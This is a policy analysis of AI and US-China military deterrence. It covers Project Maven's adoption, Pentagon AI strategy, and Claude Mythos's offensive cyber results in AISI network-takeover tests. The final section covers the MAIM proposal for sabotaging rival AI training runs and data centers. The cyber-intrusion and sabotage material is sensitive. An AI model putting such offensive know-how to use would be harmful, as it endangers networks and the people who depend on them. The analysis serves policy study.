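Some critics think Washington overestimates China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win the race if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title compares this error to the Cold War overestimate of Soviet missile strength. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, the U.S. Air Force forecast in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was badly wrong because it was based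 on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, and they produced far less.

Qian finds a similar mistake in arguments about AI that treat resources as abilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. China's surveillance data are also less useful than they sound, because labs increasingly improve their models with specialized training data, and China's industry for producing such data is still young.

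One weakness of the analogy is that the United States was far enough ahead in missiles to badly misjudge the Soviet program and still be safe. In AI it is ahead by perhaps seven months, so a fairly small error could matter. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, used the short lead to argue for speed, saying that "every month counts". Vagle's claim that people misread China's capabilities is easier to defend than the claim that the United States could safely slow down for a year.

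Fear of a missile gap ended when American satellites found only a handful of Soviet missiles. Outside researchers can similarly test China's public models, but not the ones its labs keep private. The alarm may also weaken deterrence, because officials who insist that China is about to catch up give Beijing a reason to think that any American advantage will soon be gone.

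## Project Maven and the time armed forces take to absorb AI

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, probably provides the fullest public record of how long armed forces take to put AI to use. The record tests the absorption condition most directly and offers some evidence on effect, duration and need. It can't show much about belief or restraint because it covers American users, not what a rival's leaders think of them.

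### From drone video to targeting

Robert Work signed the memo that created Project Maven on April 26, 2017, three months before he left the Pentagon, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The team first wanted image recognition software that could detect and track people and objects in pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites.

The Army first gave the work to a military intelligence brigade. Cukor wanted to link intelligence with operations, so that the people who find targets could pass them straight to the people who fire at them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Cukor found a partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army sends first to sudden crises. In 2020 the corps began the Scarlet Dragon exercises, at first around a table in the basement of its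 headquarters. Soldiers and software companies used these exercises to develop the Maven Smart System.

Maven collects images and other data from sources such as satellites and drones, and its algorithms mark possible targets. Analysts check them, and an officer decides which to attack. The software then sends the strike request up the chain of command and passes an approved target to a unit that can hit it. Analysts later record the damage in the same system. Without Maven, soldiers do most of this by hand, and the Army staff who direct artillery have no easy access to satellite images.

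In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September.

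The Marine Corps moved more slowly. It gave dozens of units access in August 2025, but only over a secret network. Since October 1, 2026, all its commands have been able to use Maven on any network they are cleared for (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines used it in one month that summer, equal to roughly 3 percent of the active-duty force.

A whole armed service got access to the system nine and a half years after Work's memo. That figure overstates the delay for any one capability, because the system does far more than Work asked for in the memo.

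### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's effect is a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American cell that handled urgent targets in that war is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff to draw on.

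The study gives readers little with which to check the claimed hundredfold reduction. Its researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one exercise, and used data shared by the corps. Probasco doesn't define "performance", gives no error rates or number of targets per hour, and cites no source for the two staff numbers. Some of the 2,000 may have done work, such as collecting intelligence, that people outside the cell still do. The study also compares staffing in exercises with staffing in a war. CSET had a formal agreement with the corps and chose the case as a success that others could learn from.

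The claim is still believable as a statement about labor, because software is good at searching images and passing messages. Army leaders hoped to go much further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. A team of 20 would have to make 50 decisions each per hour, or one every 72 seconds. Nobody could examine each target closely at that pace, so the result would depend heavily on the software being right.

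Soldiers using Maven noticed that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they could fix such problems and test the new version soon afterward.

In the most specific claim about Maven's use in war, Pentagon officials told reporters that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, or about 21 an hour. This is evidence of heavy use, but nobody has shown how many of the targets were correct, how many of the strikes mattered, or how many strikes American forces would have carried out without Maven. A journalist who wrote a history of the project told The Wire China that people had been debating military AI without concrete information about its use on the battlefield.

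Better targeting also can't make up for a shortage of ammunition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the war had shown that the department needed a better view of its munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A force that finds targets faster can use up its missiles faster, and the war left American stocks badly depleted. In a war over Taiwan, software like Maven would lower China's chance of winning only while the defenders still had munitions.

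### Adoption capacity

Adoption capacity is an armed force's ability to pay for, organize around and train for a new technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed the idea in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which argues that every military innovation requires money and organizational change. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian uses that help pay for its development. The organizational change required depends on how differently the force must recruit, train and fight. Few navies have aircraft carriers because they require a great deal of both. An innovation that is cheap but requires a lot of reorganization tends to favor young or flexible organizations over rich, established ones.

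Maven is fairly cheap. Its contract, which covers about five years, is capped at less than a sixth of what Taiwan committed to spend on 66 new F-16s.

Reorganization was harder. When Cukor turned the project toward artillery, he took money and attention from the intelligence staff who had expected to benefit. Some soldiers thought at first that the software didn't work. The project needed officers who understood combat, AI and government contracts, and few people understand all three. It also relied on companies willing to start work before they had a contract, sometimes at a loss.

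Engineers from Palantir and other firms worked alongside the soldiers during exercises, and some deployed abroad with them. People in government and industry told the CSET researchers that this contact was a main reason for the project's success. Their account supports the earlier suggestion that a supplier's engineers can shorten fielding time. It is weaker evidence for the need condition, since at least 21 companies took part and most were not frontier labs. How much Maven now depends on frontier models is a separate question.

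The project's informality later caused problems. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven lacked formal training and enough computing power because it had not been a program of record (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). But she also thought it had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and she worried that its new status might stifle innovation. A system that a few enthusiasts built quickly may need different arrangements when a million people use it.

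If reorganization is the hard part of adopting AI, it may also protect a military's lead. A rival that stole the software would still have to run its own exercises and settle its own quarrels between intelligence and artillery officers. Gilli and Gilli argue similarly that China could not build stealth fighters from stolen plans alone.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout its economy than from inventing it first. In his ChinAI essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he adds that the more than ten such technologies he studied all spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through spectacular new weapons.

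Maven has begun to follow the same path. Stanley said it was spreading to logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes him as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

Ding's estimate of decades may still be too long for AI. Armed forces needed generators, motors and miles of cable before they could use electricity, whereas they can install new software over networks they already have. AI might also help organizations adopt it. Ding considers this possibility and responds by citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising it. One small team using early tools is weak evidence about what AI will do in 2028, but an army would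 probably find such changes harder than three engineers did.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon has tried to shorten the delay by ordering faster adoption. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". He told the department's AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law.

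The strategy also started seven projects, with first demonstrations due in six months. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology companies would look for new ways to fight with and against AI. Agent Network would develop AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles. Open Arsenal would turn intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years". Only Project Grant is explicitly about deterrence, which Hegseth wanted to change from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He didn't explain how this would work. Interpretable results would make deterrence more credible, because a rival might see more clearly what American forces could do, but "pressure" sounds closer to compellence.

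Thirty days is very short by the Pentagon's usual standards. Stanley said in September 2026 that the security approval a system needs before it can run on a military network can take up to 18 months, though officials were reviewing the process. Even a chatbot for routine work took more than six months. The Pentagon announced on February 9 that it would add ChatGPT to its AI portal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, but personnel didn't get the military version until around the end of August. Later updates may go faster now that ChatGPT is connected to the portal.

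### Users and military effect

The portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and is meant for all three million military and civilian personnel. It had a million users within two months and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Around September 1, the total since launch was still only a little over 1.7 million (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). Three weeks later, a senior official claimed more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok might explain the jump, but the two figures may also count different things. The number of "power users", about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*), is probably a better guide to regular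 use.

By any of these counts, the portal spread very quickly for military software. People use it mostly for office work. The military version of ChatGPT handles sensitive but unclassified information, and the department recommends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for writing memos, making slides and drafting award recommendations, but some doubted that it added much to military strength. Others worried about invented answers and leaks of sensitive information.

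If each of half a million regular users saved one hour a week, the department would gain 500,000 hours a week, the work of 12,500 full-time employees or about 0.4 percent of its workforce. That would be worthwhile, but it would give China no reason to change its estimate of whether an invasion of Taiwan would succeed. If Ding is right, the portal could matter more later, as people who learned to use AI for paperwork applied it to moving fuel and ammunition.

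Hegseth told the AI office to measure "mission impact" as well as usage. For the effect condition, useful measures would include how much faster a unit finds and hits a moving ship, how many of its targets turn out to be decoys, and how much supply reaches units under attack. The figures officials have announced for GenAI.mil are mainly user counts.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

Chinese strategists call their effort "intelligentization" and hope it will let their forces catch up with American ones and eventually surpass them. Anthropic writes that the Chinese military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic gives no quantities, and the claim supports its case for tighter chip controls. Buying the models would not prove that units can use them, just as the Pentagon's orders for Replicator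 drones did not put them in the Pacific. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the Chinese military can run its models on closed networks without waiting for the company's help.

China also faces obstacles, including a shortage of combat data. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of data from military and intelligence operations among America's advantages, and claims that no other military can replicate them. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has little combat experience to draw on when training or testing targeting software. But the American advantage may be smaller than it looks, because much of the data comes from wars against insurgents, who had no navy and few ways to jam sensors.

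Officer training is another obstacle to absorbing AI. Chinese military newspapers have complained for about a decade of officers with "five incapables", who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Such officers would struggle to notice when software was wrong. But leaders who distrust their officers' judgment have an extra reason to want software that gives advice.

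China's command system could also reduce the benefit of software like Maven. A commander shares authority with a political commissar, and Communist Party committees make important decisions. Maven saved labor by letting a small cell see the data and send requests quickly. A Chinese unit would gain less from similar software if each request had to wait for a committee, though commanders might have more freedom once a war began.

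Experts disagree about whether China would adopt military AI faster overall. Amodei argued in 2025 that if the two countries had equally good models, China could probably devote more talent, money and attention to military uses. Ding thinks the opposite is more likely. He reports that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. The cloud figure covers businesses, so it is only indirect evidence about the armed forces.

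### What fielding times do to a model lead

The disagreement matters because of the equation introduced earlier:

fielded lead = model lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time.

The table applies it to three model leads. The fielding times are assumptions, not measurements.

| American model lead | U.S. needs 24 months, China 12 | U.S. needs 24 months, China 36 | Both need 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
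| 6 months | 6 months behind | 18 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 12 months | No lead | 24 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| 24 months | 12 months ahead | 36 months ahead | 24 months ahead |

In the first column, American forces keep only 12 months of a 24-month model lead (24 + 12 − 24 = 12). Under the same assumptions, a six-month lead, which is close to most current estimates, becomes a six-month deficit, and Chinese forces would be the first to use capabilities American labs invented. If Ding is right about China's slow adoption, the second column is more accurate, and the fielded lead could be much longer than the model lead.

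The third column follows from Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new capability "in weeks, not years". If that is true of both countries, their fielding times cancel out and only the model lead matters. Anthropic applies the claim to autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating swarms. Ding points out that the claim's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the weapons development and testing cycle has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

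Maven's history suggests that both sides are partly right. An armed force first has to build a system, connect it to its data, get it approved and train people to use it, which took years for Maven. After that, it may need only weeks to replace one model with a better one. Hegseth's 30-day target is plausible for replacing a model, provided the new one does the same job and testers can check it quickly.

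Anthropic's claim is most convincing for finding software vulnerabilities. A small team of specialists can do this on computers it already has, with no new equipment to manufacture, and a better model could help within days. The team would still need time to get into a particular network and plan an attack.

Targeting software falls in between. A country at war can send an update to drones its crews already fly, and learn within days whether it works. In peacetime the same update would probably need more testing, because a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops with no battle to justify the risk.

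A timescale of weeks is least plausible for a drone swarm that does not exist yet, because someone has to build the drones, fit them with radios that resist jamming, and train crews to launch and recover them. Practical problems like these caused most of Replicator's delays. China might field a swarm sooner because its companies dominate the commercial drone market, but its forces would also have to practice with it. Ding's longer timescale fits best where AI changes how a whole force plans, supplies itself and makes decisions, since thousands of people then have to change how they work.

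## Claude Mythos and the difficulty of showing a secret capability

Finding software vulnerabilities may be the military use of AI that benefits soonest from a better model, but this capability is also one of the hardest to show a rival without making it less effective. Anthropic's Mythos models, which became public knowledge in April 2026, are therefore a good test of the belief condition. They also offer some evidence on duration, but little on effect, because no government has acknowledged using them in a war. They cannot show whether Chinese leaders have changed any military plan because of them.

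### What became public in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on sale. It published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model that customers could not buy. Anthropic gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a program to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had similar tools. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

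These were Anthropic's own claims, and some people doubted them. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether they were hype or marketing. Commenters recalled that GPT-2's developer had also announced a model and withheld it on safety grounds.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated 32-step company network described earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in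 May, took over the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Each version had only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, also had Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations, with half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which relays the story, says it is unclear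 whether anyone has used the model in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

The public has heard two different accounts of how Mythos did against American classified systems. Senator Mark Warner said on June 11 that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Later that month, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours when intelligence agencies tested it on their own systems. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it. Readers in Beijing would have had to guess which account was closer to the truth.

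### Weapons that stop working once the target knows

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if America attacks. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret. The secrecy was simply a mistake, because the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it.

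A cyber weapon is different because it exploits a particular flaw, which the target can repair once it learns of it. Green and Long call such weapons and techniques "clandestine capabilities." In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to regain some of its tracking ability. Announcing such a capability without proof is safer, but the rival may well think it is a bluff.

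The worked example from the first section can be extended to cover this dilemma. There, the defender's AI cuts the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.35, and the rival keeps the peace if it puts its chance below 0.4. Suppose the AI is a cyber weapon. The rival believes with probability q that it works, and whatever the defender reveals lets the rival remove a share r of its effect. The rival then estimates its chance of winning as

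0.5 − 0.15 × q × (1 − r).

This falls below 0.4 only if q × (1 − r) is greater than two-thirds. If the weapon is secret and the rival thinks it only 30 percent likely to work, the product is 0.3 and the rival attacks. A full demonstration might make the rival 95 percent sure the weapon works but let it remove half the effect, so the product is 0.475 and the rival still attacks. If the defender reveals just enough to make the rival 80 percent sure while letting it remove only a tenth of the effect, the product is 0.72 and deterrence holds, though narrowly.

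### Choosing what to reveal

While he was running the Third Offset at the Pentagon, Robert Work said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage," according to the NZ Herald. To make potential enemies hesitate, the Pentagon had recently publicized its Strategic Capabilities Office, which had worked mostly out of public view since 2012. It kept other items in the budget secret so that they would still be useful if deterrence failed.

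Work also said he knew "for certain" that China's idea of deterrence rested on demonstrated capabilities (Pellerin, 2016, *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says*). If so, hidden weapons do little to deter China. At the same event, Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, described deterrence as capability times resolve times signaling, so there is no deterrence if any of the three is zero.

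Green and Long propose two considerations for deciding what to reveal. One is whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, was hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so secrecy was the obvious choice. But in 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defense communications, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. Those intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, likewise finds that states are more likely to signal a capability that can be duplicated when they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

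Deception might also let a state show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the Soviets learned that American stealth aircraft were real, while the United States apparently fed them misleading technical details. As of 1988, the CIA had seen no Soviet system able to counter stealth.

The first consideration applies differently to Mythos and to the flaws it finds. A flaw in a Chinese military network would be easy for China to repair and hard for the United States to replace quickly, so the United States has good reason to hide it. The general ability to find flaws is less rare, since Anthropic had a better version within weeks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has similar ability. It is also hard to counter, because China would have to secure an enormous amount of software. AISI could therefore publish how well Mythos attacks a simulated network without warning anyone about a real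 target. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends something similar for antiship missiles. A navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance and keep the technical data secret.

Project Glasswing blurs this separation. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechSpot. When a partner repairs a flaw in a common operating system, Chinese users can usually install the update too, and the NSA loses a possible way into their networks. The program provides unusually strong evidence of what Mythos can do because it discloses some flaws that could have been used in attacks.

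China can also respond by building a similar model instead of repairing its software. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that one Chinese firm already claims to find vulnerabilities with AI on nearly the same scale as Mythos. American officials have the same difficulty judging that claim as Chinese officials have judging Anthropic's.

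### Why a missile is easier to display

A test of an AI model reveals less than a missile test, and its results go out of date faster. A foreign government can track a missile test by radar and learn how far the missile flies and how close it lands to its target. Those findings will probably still hold five years later.

One reason is that a model's performance depends on what its users give it. AISI gave Mythos access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its results were still improving at that limit, so an intelligence agency that used more tokens might do better. But the model faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The score is therefore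 neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the NSA could do to a Chinese command network. The NSA's success would depend heavily on what it already knew about the network and whether it had a way in.

Software also changes quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months in February. Mythos and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. If abilities double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year, so last year's test would give a rival a badly outdated estimate.

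Even physical weapons can mislead observers. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked stronger, although the American technology was far superior. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime, and an AI model gives observers even less to look at. Benchmark scores may mislead as the Soviet deck guns did, because they are easy to see but only loosely related to how a battle would go.

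The owner of a secret weapon may misjudge it too. Holmes warns that forces tend to get less out of a weapon they have never practiced with under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which most players cannot know what a secret capability does and must trust that it will work. One American wargamer called such a capability "magic pixie dust". Commanders who learn about a cyber weapon this way will find it hard to plan around, let alone use for deterrence.

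### Comparing the signals

A rival has to consider whether a country without the capability would have sent the same signal. Scholars call a signal costly if sending it has a downside that a bluffer would rather avoid. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies this idea to AI and distinguishes four mechanisms: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, a one-time cost at the outset, a cost that continues over time, and an upfront cost that the sender can later reduce.

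They deal mainly with intentions, and the price of a signal is a good guide to those. A government that spends billions on military AI is clearly serious about it, but the software may still not work. For capability, the difficulty of faking a signal matters more than its price.

Suppose a rival is 30 percent sure that a model can do what its developer claims. If developers make such claims 90 percent of the time when they are true and 60 percent of the time when they are false, the claim should raise the rival's confidence only to 39 percent. Suppose instead that the model passes an independent test that capable models pass 90 percent of the time and weaker models pass 15 percent of the time. The pass should raise the rival's confidence from 30 to 72 percent, just above the two-thirds needed for deterrence in the earlier example if the rival can't repair anything.

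The table compares the available signals. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Signal | Cost to the sender | Credibility | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluations | Low, unless someone exposes an error | Low, because they are also marketing | What the model can do, but no targets |
| Third-party tests | Fairly low | High for the conditions tested | General strengths and weaknesses |
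| Military exercises | Moderate | Moderate, higher if a rival can watch | Tactics and how well units are trained |
| Budgets and contracts | High | High for intentions, low for performance | Priorities and delivery dates |
| Repaired flaws | Loss of possible weapons | High | The flaws themselves |
| Use in combat | Very high | Very high for that kind of operation | Methods that every other country can study |

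Third-party tests seem to be the best option, since they are fairly convincing and reveal little. A rival may distrust a tester that is part of an allied government, as AISI is, but AISI's report is more believable because it describes where the model failed. Efforts to protect the American lead can interfere with this testing. In June the Trump administration abruptly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and IBTimes UK reports that this cut off AISI too, although allies kept access to Mythos Preview.

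Some signals are convincing because the sender would rather not have sent them. Reports that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was using Mythos embarrassed the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a security risk. The reports suggest that the NSA found the model valuable. Officials also had little reason to invent flaws in their own classified systems, but by admitting to those flaws they revealed both an American weakness and an American strength.

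Cryptography could ease the trade-off. A lab could publish a digital fingerprint of a flaw without revealing anything about it, then release the details once the software's owner had fixed the flaw. Anyone could then check that the lab had known about the flaw when it published the fingerprint. A government could do the same, but the rival would get proof only after the flaw had lost its military value.

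### What Beijing appears to believe

Chinese observers have taken Mythos seriously. One commentary in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described its restricted release as a bet that publicizing a danger would lead people to defend against it. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon". He complained that American organizations could use it to search for China's vulnerabilities while China could not even look at it. He wanted a Chinese equivalent to provide "reciprocal" deterrence, as nuclear states deter one another.

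Chinese officials appear to share some of this concern. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

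Zhou and Chen both have reasons to exaggerate in public, because Zhou sells security software and Chen's ministry gains importance from foreign threats. Stalin belittled the atomic bomb in public while fearing it in private, and Chinese officials could be doing the reverse. But the unnamed officials expressed similar worries, and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and elite universities responding by building AI agents and training specialists. Many influential people in China therefore probably believe American models are dangerous hacking tools.

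Deterrence over Taiwan also requires Beijing to believe that these tools would make an invasion fail or do China too much harm to be worthwhile. The Chinese statements contain nothing about this. A planner in Beijing could accept everything AISI reported and still expect the navy's networks to keep working, or expect the fleet to cross the strait even if they failed.

### Underrating and overrating a rival's AI

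Unless the United States reveals something, China may underrate American cyber weapons and attack anyway, like the uninformed rival in the first section.

If China overrated them, it would be more cautious, which would suit the United States for a while. War on the Rocks notes that selective disclosure can also lead a rival to waste money, and cites the American decisions to reveal the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft late in the Cold War. But deterrence that rests on an exaggeration can collapse as soon as something like a leak or a failed operation exposes it, and the defender may have neglected its other forces in the meantime.

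Exaggeration also encourages the rival to catch up. In 2016 Work was confident that China and Russia believed the United States had a competitive advantage, and he found it ironic that this belief was making them spend heavily to end it. Zhou's call for a Chinese Mythos is a similar response. A frightened rival might also attack the American AI projects.

Mythos may do more for deterrence by strengthening American defenses, which depend less on secrecy. If Glasswing's partners repair a flaw in the software that runs an American port, the repair still works after China learns of it. China could then expect less from a cyberattack meant to paralyze American forces at the start of a war, the kind of first strike that worried Mearsheimer in 2018. American officials could talk openly about such repairs, but Chinese planners would still have to guess how many flaws remained.

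## The proposal for mutual sabotage of AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI can attack the project that produces it, for example by corrupting a training run or bombing a data center. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy". They argued that great powers would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to make one of them dominant, and that fear of sabotage could keep all of them from attempting such a project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

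The proposal builds on the lab leaders' boldest claim, that AI can give one country dominance, to argue that seeking dominance is dangerous. It tests the restraint condition most directly. It also tests effect and belief, but has little to do with absorption or need. No race for AI dominance has yet finished, so the evidence is mostly theory and analogy.

### From espionage to attacks on data centers

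*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. It defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had superhuman scientists and engineers, it could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back. For example, an American promise to use the technology only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia.

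They think the most likely path to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. As evidence that frontier labs are planning for this, they quote Amodei's remark that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

A worried state would begin with espionage. If it decided that a project was too dangerous, it could secretly sabotage a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort use missiles or bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects easy targets because the data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Data centers have already been attacked in a war. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

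MAIM relies mainly on denial. The saboteur stops the project, so it does not need to retaliate afterward, and the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Most such sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive, because its target would not be about to attack anyone.

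To reduce the risk of accidental escalation, they want governments to explain which projects would provoke which responses, keep discussing where the red lines are, and let one another verify what their data centers are doing. They also advise against protecting a project so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. The choices a frightened rival would face help explain this advice, which would otherwise seem odd for a country that expects sabotage.

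### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may fight anyway, and Robert Powell developed one of his reasons in 2006. A government that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's bargain, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. A rival that expects a large enough shift in power may prefer to fight before the shift happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the point that this can happen even when both sides have complete information about each other. In the late 1940s, some American officials reasoned the same way when they discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons.

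In the first section's example, AI cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.35. War was then worth 0.35 × 100 − 30 = 5 to the rival and peace was worth 10, so it kept the peace. Now suppose the American lead is growing and the rival expects that it will eventually have to accept terms worth only 3. War is worth 5, so the rival attacks. The United States could promise terms worth 8, which the rival would prefer to war. But once dominant, the United States could still impose the terms worth 3, so the rival has no reason to believe the promise.

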